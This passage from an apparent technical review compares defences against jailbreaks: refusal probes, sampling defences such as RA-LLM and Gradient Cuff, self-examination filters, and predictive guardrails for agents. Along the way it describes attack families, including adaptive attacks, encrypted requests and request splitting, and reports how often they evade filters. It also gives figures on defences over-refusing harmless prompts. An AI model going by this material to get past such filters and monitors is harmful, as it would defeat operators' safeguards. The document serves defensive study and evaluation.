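The information may also not be specific to the model. Activations represent a prompt's topic and tone, which alone predict refusals fairly well, as Reuter and Schulze's text classifier showed. A good control would train a second probe on a different model's activations for the same prompts to predict the first model's refusals. If the second probe did equally well, the first would show no privileged access.

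The separate signals also suggest why a model might find it hard to report its own refusal signal. A request for a forecast quotes the prompt inside a longer question. The model can still judge the quoted prompt as harmful, because the harm signal forms while it reads the instruction. But the refusal signal seems to form at the tokens that close the user's turn, which now follow the forecast question. It may mostly reflect whether the model will refuse that harmless question. The model would then have to rely on its harm judgement, and would predict refusal for jailbreaks that work. No experiment has tested this explanation, and a model could still simulate its response in some other way.

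A literature search in October 2026 found no study that compares a probe's forecasts with the model's stated forecasts on the same harmful prompts. Such a study could collect jailbreaks that sometimes succeed, estimate how often the model complies with each one by sampling repeatedly, and compare four forecasts:

| Forecast | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The model's stated forecast | What the model can report |
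| A probe on the model reading the prompt as a real request | What information is present when the model is about to respond |
| A probe on the model reading the prompt inside a forecast question | Whether the information is still present when someone asks |
| A probe on a different model reading the prompt | How much the prompt reveals without knowledge of this model |

The researcher should leave whole attack methods out of the probes' training data, and should also test a version of the model trained to forecast on the same examples. If the third forecast were accurate but the stated one were still poor after that training, the information would be present in the model when it is asked the question but missing from its answer. If both forecasts were poor, the model would lack the information at that point.

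## Classifiers that sample the model's own refusals

The probes in the last section needed many labelled examples to learn to recognise a coming refusal. An operator can avoid this training by running the model and counting its refusals. Three defences from 2023 and 2024 do this. They let the model respond to a prompt and, if it complies, check whether it refuses altered versions of the same request.

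This method tests for jailbreaks, which often depend on their exact wording. If the model answers a prompt but keeps refusing slightly different versions of it, the wording has probably bypassed a refusal that the model would normally have given. The method doesn't quite forecast compliance, because by then the operator already knows that the model will comply.

### RA-LLM: deleting parts of the prompt

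Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*, proposed the simplest of the three, RA-LLM:

1. The model responds to the original prompt. If it refuses, the process ends there.
2. Otherwise, a program makes 20 copies of the prompt and deletes a random 30% of the tokens from each.
3. The model writes the first 10 tokens of a response to each copy, and the program searches them for refusal phrases.
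4. If the model refused more than 20% of the copies, the user gets a refusal. If not, the user gets the original response.

This takes up to 21 calls to the model. The threshold can't be zero because deletions sometimes turn a harmless question into nonsense. "Do you like apples?" might become "Do you apples?", and a program that detects refusals by searching for phrases can mistake an apology for not understanding for a refusal.

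The table shows attack success before and after the defence on two early open-weight models. The last row gives the share of 150 harmless questions that the model refused.

| | Vicuna 7B | Guanaco 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Computed strings, one for each request | 98.7% → 10.7% | 96.0% → 6.7% |
| Computed strings meant to work on many requests | 83.3% → 11.3% | 78.7% → 8.7% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 98.7% → 12.0% | 94.7% → 9.3% |
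| TAP, in which another model revises the prompt | 98.0% → 16.0% | 98.0% → 12.7% |
| AutoDAN | 90.7% → 42.0% | 98.7% → 16.7% |
| Harmless questions refused | 0.7% → 1.3% | 4.7% → 8.0% |

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate of handwritten jailbreaks fell from 82% to 8% with no increase in refusals of harmless questions. But these questions came from ordinary Bing searches, few of which sound dangerous.

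Cao and colleagues also prove that RA-LLM will reject certain jailbreaks, but at the default settings the guarantee can only cover adversarial texts one token long. It requires the model to refuse damaged copies of the bare harmful request with a probability above t + c, where t is the threshold of 0.2 and c is the chance that at least one token of the adversarial text survives the deletions. For one token, c is 0.7. For two, it is at least 0.91, so t + c exceeds 1 and no model can meet the condition. RA-LLM worked on much longer adversarial texts because, in the attacks tested, damaging the text was usually enough to stop the attack, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

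The tests against attackers who know about the defence are also weak. When the researchers ran TAP and AutoDAN directly against RA-LLM, neither attack ever succeeded. But prompts that the same attacks had produced for the undefended Vicuna got past RA-LLM 16% and 42% of the time. An attacker could have done better by ignoring the defence, which suggests that the adapted attacks were poor.

### How a few refusals become a decision

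Suppose that a defence makes 10 altered copies and rejects the prompt if the model refuses at least 3. If the model refuses each copy with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of rejection is

1 − (1 − q)^10 − 10q(1 − q)^9 − 45q²(1 − q)^8.

The three subtracted terms are the chances of no refusals, exactly one and exactly two. With q = 0.05, which might describe a harmless prompt that deletions occasionally garble, the result is 1 − 0.5987 − 0.3151 − 0.0746, or about 1.2%. With q = 0.5, it is 1 − 56/1024, or 94.5%, whereas a single altered copy would catch the prompt only half the time.

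The 1.2% applies to a single prompt whose copies the model refuses 5% of the time, not to a set of prompts with an average refusal rate of 5%. If 10% of harmless prompts have a 50% refusal rate and the rest are never refused, the average is still 5%, but the defence would reject about 9.5% of the harmless prompts.

Small changes to the threshold also affect how often harmless prompts are rejected. A threshold of more than 20% of 20 copies requires at least five refusals, but an appendix to the RA-LLM paper describes stopping at four. A harmless prompt with a 5% refusal rate has about a 0.3% chance of rejection if five refusals are required and 1.6% if four are.

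### Gradient Cuff: how sharply refusals change

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, start by running the model on the unaltered prompt ten times. They define the refusal loss as the probability that the model doesn't refuse, and estimate it by

f = 1 − (number of refusals) / N,

where N is the number of responses, here 10. The defence has two steps:

1. If f is below 0.5, meaning that at least six of the ten responses are refusals, it rejects the prompt.
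2. Otherwise, it measures how sharply f changes when the prompt changes slightly, and rejects the prompt if the change is too sharp.

The changes in the second step don't alter any words. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, before processing it. Gradient Cuff adds the same small random list to the embedding of every token, samples another ten responses, and recalculates f. It does this for ten random lists, u₁ to u₁₀, and combines the results into an estimated gradient:

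g = Σ [(f after adding μuᵢ − f before) / μ] × uᵢ,

where μ = 0.02 sets the size of the change. For example, if the model refuses one response in ten before a change and six in ten after it, f falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and the term in square brackets is −0.5 / 0.02 = −25. The defence rejects the prompt if the length of g exceeds a threshold. The operator chooses the threshold so that the two steps together reject no more than a set share of harmless validation prompts, 5% in the main experiments.

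The full test takes 10 × 11 = 110 calls. Prompts that fail the first step need only 10.

Hu and colleagues tested six kinds of attack on 100 AdvBench requests, and 100 harmless prompts from a public chatbot site:

| | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success without the defence, judged by GPT-4 | 16.2% | 46.4% |
| Attack success with it, judged by GPT-4 | 2.8% | 13.0% |
| Attack prompts refused, first step only | 69.8% | 29.6% |
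| Attack prompts refused, both steps | 88.3% | 74.3% |
| Harmless prompts refused, both steps | 2.2% | 3.4% |

Attack success on Vicuna, measured by phrase matching, fell from 76.7% to 25.7%. Both figures are much higher than those based on GPT-4's judgments, so many responses that contained no refusal phrase weren't harmful.

The first step alone did little for Vicuna, which refused 23.3% of the attack prompts with no defence. Running the same prompt ten times and taking the majority result helps only if the model often refuses that prompt, and a good jailbreak makes refusals rare. Most of the benefit came from the altered versions.

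PAIR is an attack in which another model rewrites the prompt after each failure. When the researchers adapted it to target the defended Vicuna, the refusal rate fell from 69.4% to 35.6%. Adapting the attacks made much less difference in the other five combinations of model and attack they tried.

### Backtranslation: recovering the plain request

The third defence doesn't alter the attacker's prompt but discards it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, reason that a harmful response usually reveals what the user wanted, however well the prompt hid it:

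1. The model responds to the prompt. If it refuses, the process ends there.
2. A second model reads only the response and guesses what request it answers. If several requests are possible, it gives the most harmful one.
3. The original model responds to the guessed request. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal. If not, the user gets the original response.

A poor guess could look harmful even when the exchange was harmless. The defence therefore checks how well the guess explains the response by computing the average log-probability that the original model assigns to the response's first 150 tokens, given the guess. If the average is below −2 (a typical probability of about 14% per token), the defence ignores the guess and returns the response. The whole process takes at most three generated texts and one extra scoring pass.

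The researchers tested it on 50 AdvBench requests. The table gives attack success before and after.

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed strings | 6% → 0% | 34% → 0% | 92% → 2% |
| AutoDAN | 36% → 2% | 60% → 2% | 96% → 4% |
| PAIR, aimed at the undefended model | 64% → 12% | 36% → 2% | 92% → 6% |
| PAIR, aimed at the defended model | 64% → 24% | 36% → 6% | 92% → 44% |
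| Persuasive rewording | 92% → 30% | not tested | not tested |

In the first four rows, an attack counts as successful only if GPT-4 rates the response 10 out of 10 for harm. A response rated 9 counts as a successful defence, so all these figures look better than they would under a stricter standard for defence.

Wang and colleagues measured the defence's effect on harmless prompts by response quality and don't report how many it wrongly refused. On a 10-point scale, average quality fell from 8.71 to 8.60 for GPT-3.5, from 7.36 to 7.26 for Llama 2, and from 6.80 to 6.34 for Vicuna. The defence returns either the original response or a refusal, so refusals should account for almost all of the fall. If a refusal scores 1 and the refused prompts would otherwise have scored the average, the defence wrongly refused roughly 8% of harmless prompts for Vicuna and 1% to 2% for the other two models.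 The shares would be larger if refusals scored higher than 1.

### Tests on newer models

All three sets of results are mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. The later tests are small, and two of them come from papers that introduce new attacks. *GRAF* (2025) reports that RA-LLM, with only five copies, reduced the success of a multi-turn attack on GPT-4o mini by 26%. In *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025), Gradient Cuff stopped every combined attack on Llama 2 and Llama 3 but let 57% to 58% through on Vicuna 7B. Vicuna had little safety training of its own, so sampling its responses produces fewer refusals.

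A related defence, SmoothLLM, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. As part of a broader comparison, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* on six open-weight models from 2024, using harmful requests with no jailbreak. It reduced the share of requests that the models answered by only 0.1 to 4 percentage points, from starting rates of 7.5% to 31.5%. RA-LLM might have done somewhat better, because it rejects a prompt when a fifth of the copies draw a refusal, whereas SmoothLLM needs a majority.

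### The cost of sampling against asking

Asking the model for a verdict should take one short call, whereas sampling takes between 2 and 110 extra ones. The published running times are hard to compare, because they depend on how long the normal responses are:

| | Most calls per prompt | Running time, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| RA-LLM | 21 | 1.1–1.2 times on attacks, 1.4 times if every copy runs |
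| Gradient Cuff | 110 | 11 times, with calls run in parallel |
| Backtranslation | 3 | 2.1 times on harmless prompts, or 1.2 times if the last response stops after 20 tokens |

RA-LLM and Gradient Cuff take longest on harmless prompts. RA-LLM stops early once it has counted enough refusals, and Gradient Cuff stops early if most of the first ten responses are refusals, but a harmless prompt triggers neither condition. Since most users send harmless prompts, the higher running times are more realistic.

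The cost of RA-LLM also rises with the length of the prompt, because the model reads 70% of it 20 more times. At GPT-4's prices, Cao and colleagues estimated an extra cost of 125% for prompts averaging 23 tokens and responses averaging 275. For a long document with a short response, the extra cost approaches 14 times the original by their formula.

Sampling was worth the extra computation for early models because they were poor at judging whether responses were harmful. When Cao and colleagues asked Vicuna to judge its own responses, 22.7% of attacks still succeeded and the filter refused 31.3% of the harmless questions, compared with 10.7% and 1.3% for RA-LLM. Asking Vicuna also added 49 seconds per prompt, compared with 4 for RA-LLM, but the researchers had limited RA-LLM's test responses to 10 tokens, and Vicuna often failed to give the yes-or-no answer they had requested. When GPT-3.5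 judged the same responses, attack success fell to 8.0%, though the filter still refused 10% of the harmless questions.

Some newer detectors try to avoid repeated calls to the model. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the logits from one pass. Its detector caught at least 99% of the computed-string attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna, but on Vicuna it also flagged 12.5% of one set of harmless instructions. Adding information from the hidden layers cut these false alarms to 0.25% but lowered detection of persuasive rewording from 84% to 64%. This approach is similar to the probes described earlier, and it loses the main advantage of sampling, which is using actual refusals as evidence.

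### Requests that the model never refuses

Models tend to give flattering answers when asked how they would behave. Sampling avoids this bias because the program counts only what the model does, so a model's false belief that it would refuse a request doesn't affect the result. The method also doesn't require the model to have any knowledge of itself.

These defences can detect only requests the model is already inclined to refuse. If the model answers a harmful request however it is worded, RA-LLM counts no refusals. In Gradient Cuff, f stays at 1 after every change, so the estimated gradient is exactly zero. Backtranslation recovers the plain request, and the model answers that too. More samples wouldn't help in any of these cases.

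Asking the model to judge such requests may work better than sampling its refusals, because a model can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the Self-Defend defence, which makes the model examine a request before answering, reduced the share of harmful requests answered to between 0% and 8.5%, far below SmoothLLM's results. It also made Gemma 2 9B flatly refuse more than half of a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. The difference between asking and sampling would be clearest in the models that Kabir and Tiganj altered by reinforcement learning, which could still rate requests as harmful but refused too few for sampling to flag many.

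Sampling also copies a model's mistaken refusals of harmless prompts. Jordan found harmless prompts that models sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Suppose a model refuses such a prompt half of the time, and refuses altered copies at the same rate. Without a defence, the user gets an answer on half of the attempts. If the defence tests 10 copies and blocks the prompt when the model refuses at least 3, the user gets an answer on fewer than 3% of attempts.

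## Filters in which a model examines prompts or responses for itself

In a self-examination filter, a model, or a second copy of it, judges each prompt or draft response before the user sees an answer, and a program blocks those judged harmful. The filter can therefore stop a jailbreak that the model recognises as harmful but would otherwise obey. SAGE, described earlier, by contrast has the model judge and respond in the same call, so the model still has to act on its own judgement.

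### LLM Self Defense

In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) proposed one of the simplest versions. The filter puts the finished response, without the user's message, into a new prompt and has the model answer yes or no to whether the text contains harmful content.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. Each model produced 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, and each then judged both sets. To get the harmful responses, they gave GPT-3.5 AdvBench requests framed as fiction or as serving a good purpose, and had Llama 2 continue a sentence that began a compliant answer.

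| Filter | Author of the responses | Accuracy, question first | Accuracy, text first | Harmless responses flagged, question first | Harmless responses flagged, text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 77% | 94.6% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 81.8% | 80% | 38% |

Llama 2 was much better at judging its own responses when the text came before the question. When the question came first, it flagged 42% of its harmless responses, including instructions for opening a spreadsheet. Phute and colleagues say that the early question made it overcautious. But putting the text first did more than reduce its caution, because it also caught slightly more harmful responses. Its d′ for telling harmful responses from harmless ones was about 2.0 with the question first and about 3.4 with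 the text first.

The paper says the filter reduces attack success to virtually zero, because it missed at most one harmful response in 50 when the text came first. However, the researchers hand-picked Llama 2's harmful responses for being explicitly harmful, which left out borderline cases. They also don't report how often their attacks worked without the filter.

The experiment tests whether models can recognise harmful responses. It doesn't test the claim in the paper's subtitle that models "know they are being tricked", because the filter reads a response without the prompt that produced it. A model can recognise instructions for making explosives without knowing that anyone tricked it into writing them. The filter doesn't predict whether a jailbreak will succeed either, because the response already exists. Judging responses is probably easier than judging jailbreak prompts because, as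 backtranslation assumes, a response usually reveals what the prompt hid.

#### Asking compared with sampling

Yinzhi Zhao and colleagues later tested this filter on newer models and attacks, alongside two of the defences that sample a model's refusals. The table shows the average share of prompts from seven jailbreak attacks that led to a safe outcome, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
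|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.0% | 12.3% |
| RA-LLM | 62.3% | 47.4% |
| Backtranslation | 85.5% | 75.1% |
| LLM Self Defense | 80.1% | 93.6% |

Asking the model worked much better than sampling on Mistral, which has weak safety training and so produces few refusals for a sampling defence to count. On Qwen, backtranslation did slightly better than asking. Of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, RA-LLM also refused 165 when protecting Qwen and 193 when protecting Mistral.

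LLM Self Defense was unreliable on Qwen. Only 41.3% of prompts led to a safe outcome against DRA, an attack that disguises the request and has the model reconstruct it.

### Judging the prompt, the response or both

A filter that judges the prompt can block it before the model writes anything, but it has to recognize a harmful request despite the attacker's wording. In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared filters that read the prompt, the response or both, using 100 AdvBench requests, each followed by a computed string. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when each model filtered its own exchanges. An attack counted as successful if the response contained no refusal phrase and the filter let it through.

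| What the filter reads | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 95% | 45% |
| Prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Response | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 3% | 2% |

All three versions stopped nearly every attack, so the experiment provides little evidence about which is most accurate. The prompt filter uses the least computation because it reads the least text and blocks harmful prompts before the system generates a response. Judging 100 samples took about 2 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for generating 100 responses.

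Brown and colleagues conclude that computed strings make models generate harmful text without damaging their ability to classify it. Their own test of false alarms casts doubt on this. They gave the prompt filters 100 harmless instructions, such as how to brew coffee, and then added strings to them:

| Filter | Harmless instruction flagged | With exclamation marks added | With a computed string added |
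|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 2% | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 68% |

Vicuna and both Llama models could tell harmful requests from harmless ones when the prompt had no computed string, but they flagged every prompt that contained one. GPT-4 could still partly distinguish requests with a string, flagging 99% of the harmful ones and 68% of the harmless ones.

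This hardly matters to an operator, because ordinary users don't end their questions with computed strings. But it means the 0% for prompt filters may not carry over to jailbreaks in ordinary language, which the researchers didn't test.

Commercial moderation services did far worse on the same prompts. The published scores imply that, of the 100 harmful prompts carrying the string aimed at Vicuna, Microsoft's Azure service flagged 3 and OpenAI's flagged 7.

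Attackers can also target the filter itself. Brown and colleagues found that this raised attack success again, though not to the level of a model with no filter.

### SelfDefend: a second copy that reads the prompt

A filter that runs before or after the response makes the user wait. *SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this delay by running two copies of the model at once. One copy answers the prompt as usual, while the other only inspects it. The system holds back the answer until the inspecting copy writes "No", meaning it has found no problem. If that copy instead names a harmful part of the prompt, the user gets a refusal that cites that part.

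The researchers tried two instructions for the inspecting copy. The direct instruction is to quote the part of the prompt that might break its safety policies. The intent instruction is to summarise in one sentence what the user really wants, and then judge that summary. The table gives the average attack success over ten attacks and the share of 805 ordinary prompts that the system still answered.

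| | GPT-3.5, attack success | GPT-3.5, ordinary prompts answered | GPT-4, attack success | GPT-4, ordinary prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65.5% | 97.7% | 31.5% | 97.3% |
| Direct version | 59.8% | 95.7% | 5.0% | 94.6% |
| Intent version | 23.6% | 97.2% | 9.4% | 97.0% |

The direct question barely helped GPT-3.5. The inspecting copy missed 96% of AutoDAN prompts, while GPT-3.5 with no filter answered 90%. Asking for the intent first reduced the misses to 35%. GPT-4 did better with the direct question, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its greater ability to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones without extra reasoning.

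GPT-4 was also better at recognizing harmful prompts than at refusing them. It answered 74% of the prompts from DrAttack, which splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, but a copy of GPT-4 used as a filter missed only 5% of them.

In three of the four configurations, over 95% of ordinary prompts had no extra delay, because the inspecting copy usually finishes before the answer does. The share was about 80% for the intent version with GPT-3.5. The operator still pays for a second call on every prompt.

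### Checks while the model is writing

A filter can also inspect a response as the model writes it, which stops a harmful response early and doesn't depend on seeing through the prompt. Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, call their version Progressive Self-Reflection:

1. After every 32 tokens, the system adds a sentence saying that the model will check whether the text so far is harmless or harmful.
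2. It compares the probabilities that the model gives the words "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word. The model doesn't have to write a verdict.
3. If "harmless" is at least as likely, the system removes the added sentence and the model continues.
4. If "harmful" is more likely, the system goes back to the last point that passed a check and has the model write a new continuation or refuse.

The operator can limit the number of checks or continue them to the end of the response. The table gives attack success on Llama 3.1 8B.

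| | No checks | 1 check | 8 checks | Checks to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 72.9% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 28.6% | 26.5% | 22.5% | 18.4% |
| DeepInception | 86.6% | 67.6% | 32.7% | 29.1% |
| CodeChameleon | 96.4% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 60.5% |
| Average of eight attacks | 67.1% | 36.3% | 22.7% | 18.5% |

On Qwen2.5 7B, the average attack success rate fell from 47.7% to 9.2% when the checks continued to the end. CodeChameleon, which hides the request in encrypted text, remained the most successful attack on both models. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only catch what the model itself recognises as harmful.

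They report that the checks had little effect on scores in mathematics, academic knowledge and summarising conversations. But few of those tasks involve dangerous-sounding topics, so the scores don't measure how often the checks would interrupt harmless answers about subjects such as poisons or burglary.

The checks also take time, so the researchers trained a small network to predict from the model's activations how many checks a prompt needs. With Llama, this adaptive version took about 4,000 seconds on a set of harmless conversations to summarise, compared with 4,822 seconds for a single check on every response. It also let through 8% of attacks instead of 10%.

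#### SafeProbing

The SafeProbing method of Yinzhi Zhao and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its finding that signals of harm persist during a jailbroken response, also checks unfinished text. It adds the words "Note that this is" to the response and measures how readily the model would continue with "illegal and unethical". The measure is the average loss over the tokens of that phrase:

L = −(1/m) × Σ log P(token i of the phrase | the conversation so far and the earlier tokens),

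where m is the number of tokens in the phrase. The phrase fits naturally after a recipe for explosives, so L is low there, but it would be a strange way to continue a recipe for soup. The system stops the response and refuses if L falls below 2.0 (about 14% per token). It checks at a random 20% of the tokens.

The copy that does the checking differs slightly from the model that writes the responses, because the researchers fine-tuned it on a small set of responses labelled harmful or harmless so that its losses for the two kinds would differ more. With this copy, the share of jailbreak prompts that led to a safe outcome rose from 31.0% to 95.1% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 12.3% to 98.2% for Mistral 7B. The system refused 18 and 11, respectively, of the 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous.

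The models had most of this ability before the fine-tuning. Averaged over three attacks, Qwen's rate of safe outcomes rose from 90.3% to 93.1% after fine-tuning, though Mistral's rose more, from 87.4% to 97.8%.

For Qwen, an average of 41% of prompts from those three attacks led to a safe outcome when the system checked only the finished response, compared with 89% when it checked 5% of the tokens along the way. Part of this difference arises because the system refuses if any check raises an alarm, so more checks give it more chances to refuse. This also makes false alarms more likely. If each check had a 1% false alarm rate and the errors were independent, 20 checks would stop 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%, of harmless responses. The system wrongly refused few questions, which suggests that the errors are far from independent or that each check is rarely wrong.

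LLM Self Defense, which asks an explicit question about the finished response, averaged 66% on the same three attacks, so the result doesn't mean that a response can't be judged once it is finished.

*SafeBehavior* (2025) combines several of these ideas in stages. It first infers the intention behind the prompt, then has the model assess its own response, and rewrites the response if the assessment is uncertain. Starting with the check that needs the least computation saves work on obvious cases, but if an early stage wrongly rejects a prompt, the later stages cannot correct the mistake.

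### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Phute et al. and Brown et al. tested filters on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. In ordinary use, nearly all prompts are harmless, so even a small false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct alarms.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts. The share of its alarms that are right is

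(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.02) = 0.00095 / 0.02093, or about 4.5%.

In 100,000 prompts, the filter would stop 95 of the 100 attacks and 1,998 harmless prompts, or 21 harmless prompts for every attack it stopped. Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of stopped prompts that are attacks only from 4.5% to 4.8%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 49%.

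The published tests are too small to show whether a filter achieves a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. GPT-3.5 flagged none of its own 50 harmless responses, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be almost 6%. Three of Brown and colleagues' prompt filters raised no false alarms on 100 prompts, which still allows a true rate of 3%. The harmless texts in these tests were also easy to classify, with topics such as salsa dancing and changing motor oil.

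How much this matters depends on what the operator does with an alarm. If the alarm triggers a refusal, 2% of harmless users get an unhelpful answer, which some operators might accept. If it suspends the user's account or sends the conversation to a human reviewer, a filter whose alarms are false 95% of the time is much harder to accept. The alarm could also trigger a slower, more accurate check.

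### When the model and its filter fail together

An attack succeeds only if the model obeys it and the filter misses it. We can't calculate how often both fail on the same attack from their separate failure rates alone.

Suppose a model obeys 30% of attacks, and its filter misses 10% of all attacks. If the two failures are independent, 3% of attacks get through (0.3 × 0.1). The share could be as low as zero, if the model refuses every attack the filter misses, or as high as 10%, if it obeys them all. The filter could therefore stop all the attacks that would otherwise succeed, or only two thirds of them.

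The SelfDefend experiment allows a check on real models, because Wang and colleagues report how often the model answered a prompt, how often the copy inspecting the prompt failed to flag it, and how often both happened. The fourth column below is the product of the second and third.

| | Model answered | Copy missed | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct, PAIR | 33% | 11% | 3.6% | 10% |
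| GPT-4, direct, TAP | 31% | 10% | 3.1% | 8% |
| GPT-4, direct, Puzzler | 90% | 27% | 24.3% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5, intent, PAIR | 72% | 37% | 26.6% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5, intent, GCG | 56% | 28% | 15.7% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5, intent, AutoDAN | 90% | 35% | 31.5% | 31% |

On PAIR, the failures of GPT-4 and its inspecting copy were far from independent. The copy missed 11 of the attack's 100 prompts, and GPT-4 answered 10 of those 11. These 10 prompts were 30% of all the ones GPT-4 answered, which are the ones on which the filter was needed. The failures of GPT-3.5 and its copy were much closer to independent.

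A filter that shares the generator's weights may fail on the same requests. If training never taught a model that a certain kind of request is harmful, the model will answer such requests and its copy will not flag them. But the GPT-4 result could have another cause. PAIR may have made some requests mild enough for a model to reasonably answer. Wang and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so these prompts would appear as failures of both the generator and the filter. A filter built on a different model would pass them too.

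Supervised fine-tuning removed the refusals of Kabir and Tiganj's models and also lowered their harm ratings, so a copy of a model fine-tuned this way would probably make a poor filter. A copy trained with reinforcement learning instead might work well.

### A model's own filter against a different model's

If using the same weights to write and check a response causes shared errors, a model should miss more of its own harmful responses than another model does. Phute and colleagues' results fit this prediction but are too small to settle it. When the question about harm came before the response, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each missed 2 of their own 50 harmful responses and none of the other's. When the response came first, each missed one of its own. Llama 2's detection of all of GPT-3.5's harmful responses is also weak evidence, because it flagged many of the harmless ones too.

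Brown and colleagues tried every combination of four filters and three generators, but nearly all the attacks failed whichever model did the filtering. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 judged Vicuna's responses better than Vicuna did, but that could simply be because GPT-3.5 was the better judge.

In a broader comparison, Phan and colleagues protected Qwen2.5 14B either with its own checks or with separate models built to detect unsafe text or jailbreaks. The table shows attack success for some of these defenses.

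| | PAIR | ReNeLLM | CodeChameleon | Average of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29.3% | 24.7% | 74.6% | 35.3% |
| Own checks, to the end | 17.4% | 13.2% | 31.5% | 9.1% |
| PromptGuard | 20.4% | 22.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| NemoGuard | 16.3% | 21.4% | 38.5% | 10.9% |
| LlamaGuard | 24.5% | 19.8% | 40.6% | 19.8% |

On average, the model's own checks did about as well as the best separate guards, and they didn't require memory for a second model. But the comparison omits the guards' false alarm rates, so some guards may have done well by blocking too much.

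Results differed widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. PromptGuard stopped every CodeChameleon prompt, while the model's own checks let almost a third succeed. But PromptGuard looks for the form of a jailbreak, so on one collection of harmful requests it lowered the violation rate only from 34.9% to 34.6%, whereas the model's own checks lowered it to 7.9%.

Using both should therefore work better than using either alone. An attack would have to get past each of them, so its success rate couldn't exceed the lower of the two figures. This limits the average success rate across the eight attacks to 5.2%, though the false alarms would also add up.

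These comparisons don't isolate the effect of shared weights, because the separate guards also differ from Qwen in size, training and the text they are given. A cleaner experiment would take two models that judge harm equally well and use each as a filter for both. If each model missed more of the attacks that succeed against it than the other model did, shared weights would be the likely reason.

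SelfDefend gives some evidence that the filter doesn't need to be the model it protects. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to imitate GPT-4's verdicts and used it to protect six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that it was about as effective as the filter based on GPT-4, with less delay. An operator may therefore do better to choose a filter for its accuracy and cost than to have the model check itself.

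### Predictions for agents that take actions

An agent that uses tools can do harm through a series of actions that each look safe. Some recent guardrails therefore ask a language model to predict the results of a proposed action before the agent takes it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with four models, each predicting the results of its own proposed actions.

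The study compared agents with no predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction but could ignore it, and agents whose actions a program blocked if the prediction was bad. The table shows scores out of 100 on office-style computer tasks. The safety score measures how well the agent kept to limits on tools, files and information.

| | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: enforced | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: enforced |
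|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Optional predictions made two of the four agents less safe. Enforced predictions made all four safer on the computer tasks, but two of them completed noticeably less of their work. On simulated household tasks, enforced predictions raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed safely from 20.4% to 33.0%, while the share fell for the other three. Enforcing predictions used 6.3 times as many tokens on the computer tasks and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks.

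With Qwen as the agent and a different model as the predictor (Gemini or DeepSeek V4 Flash), optional predictions still lowered safety. Enforced predictions still raised safety but reduced the amount of work the agent completed.

When the researchers replaced the predictions with irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose another 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that does very little breaks few rules, so a higher safety score doesn't show that the predictions were useful.

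These predictions concern the outcomes of actions, such as whether publishing a report would reveal private data. The study doesn't test whether the agent can predict its own compliance with harmful requests. But the same control would be useful for self-examination filters, because a filter that gave random verdicts would also reduce attack success, and only its rate of false alarms would show the problem.
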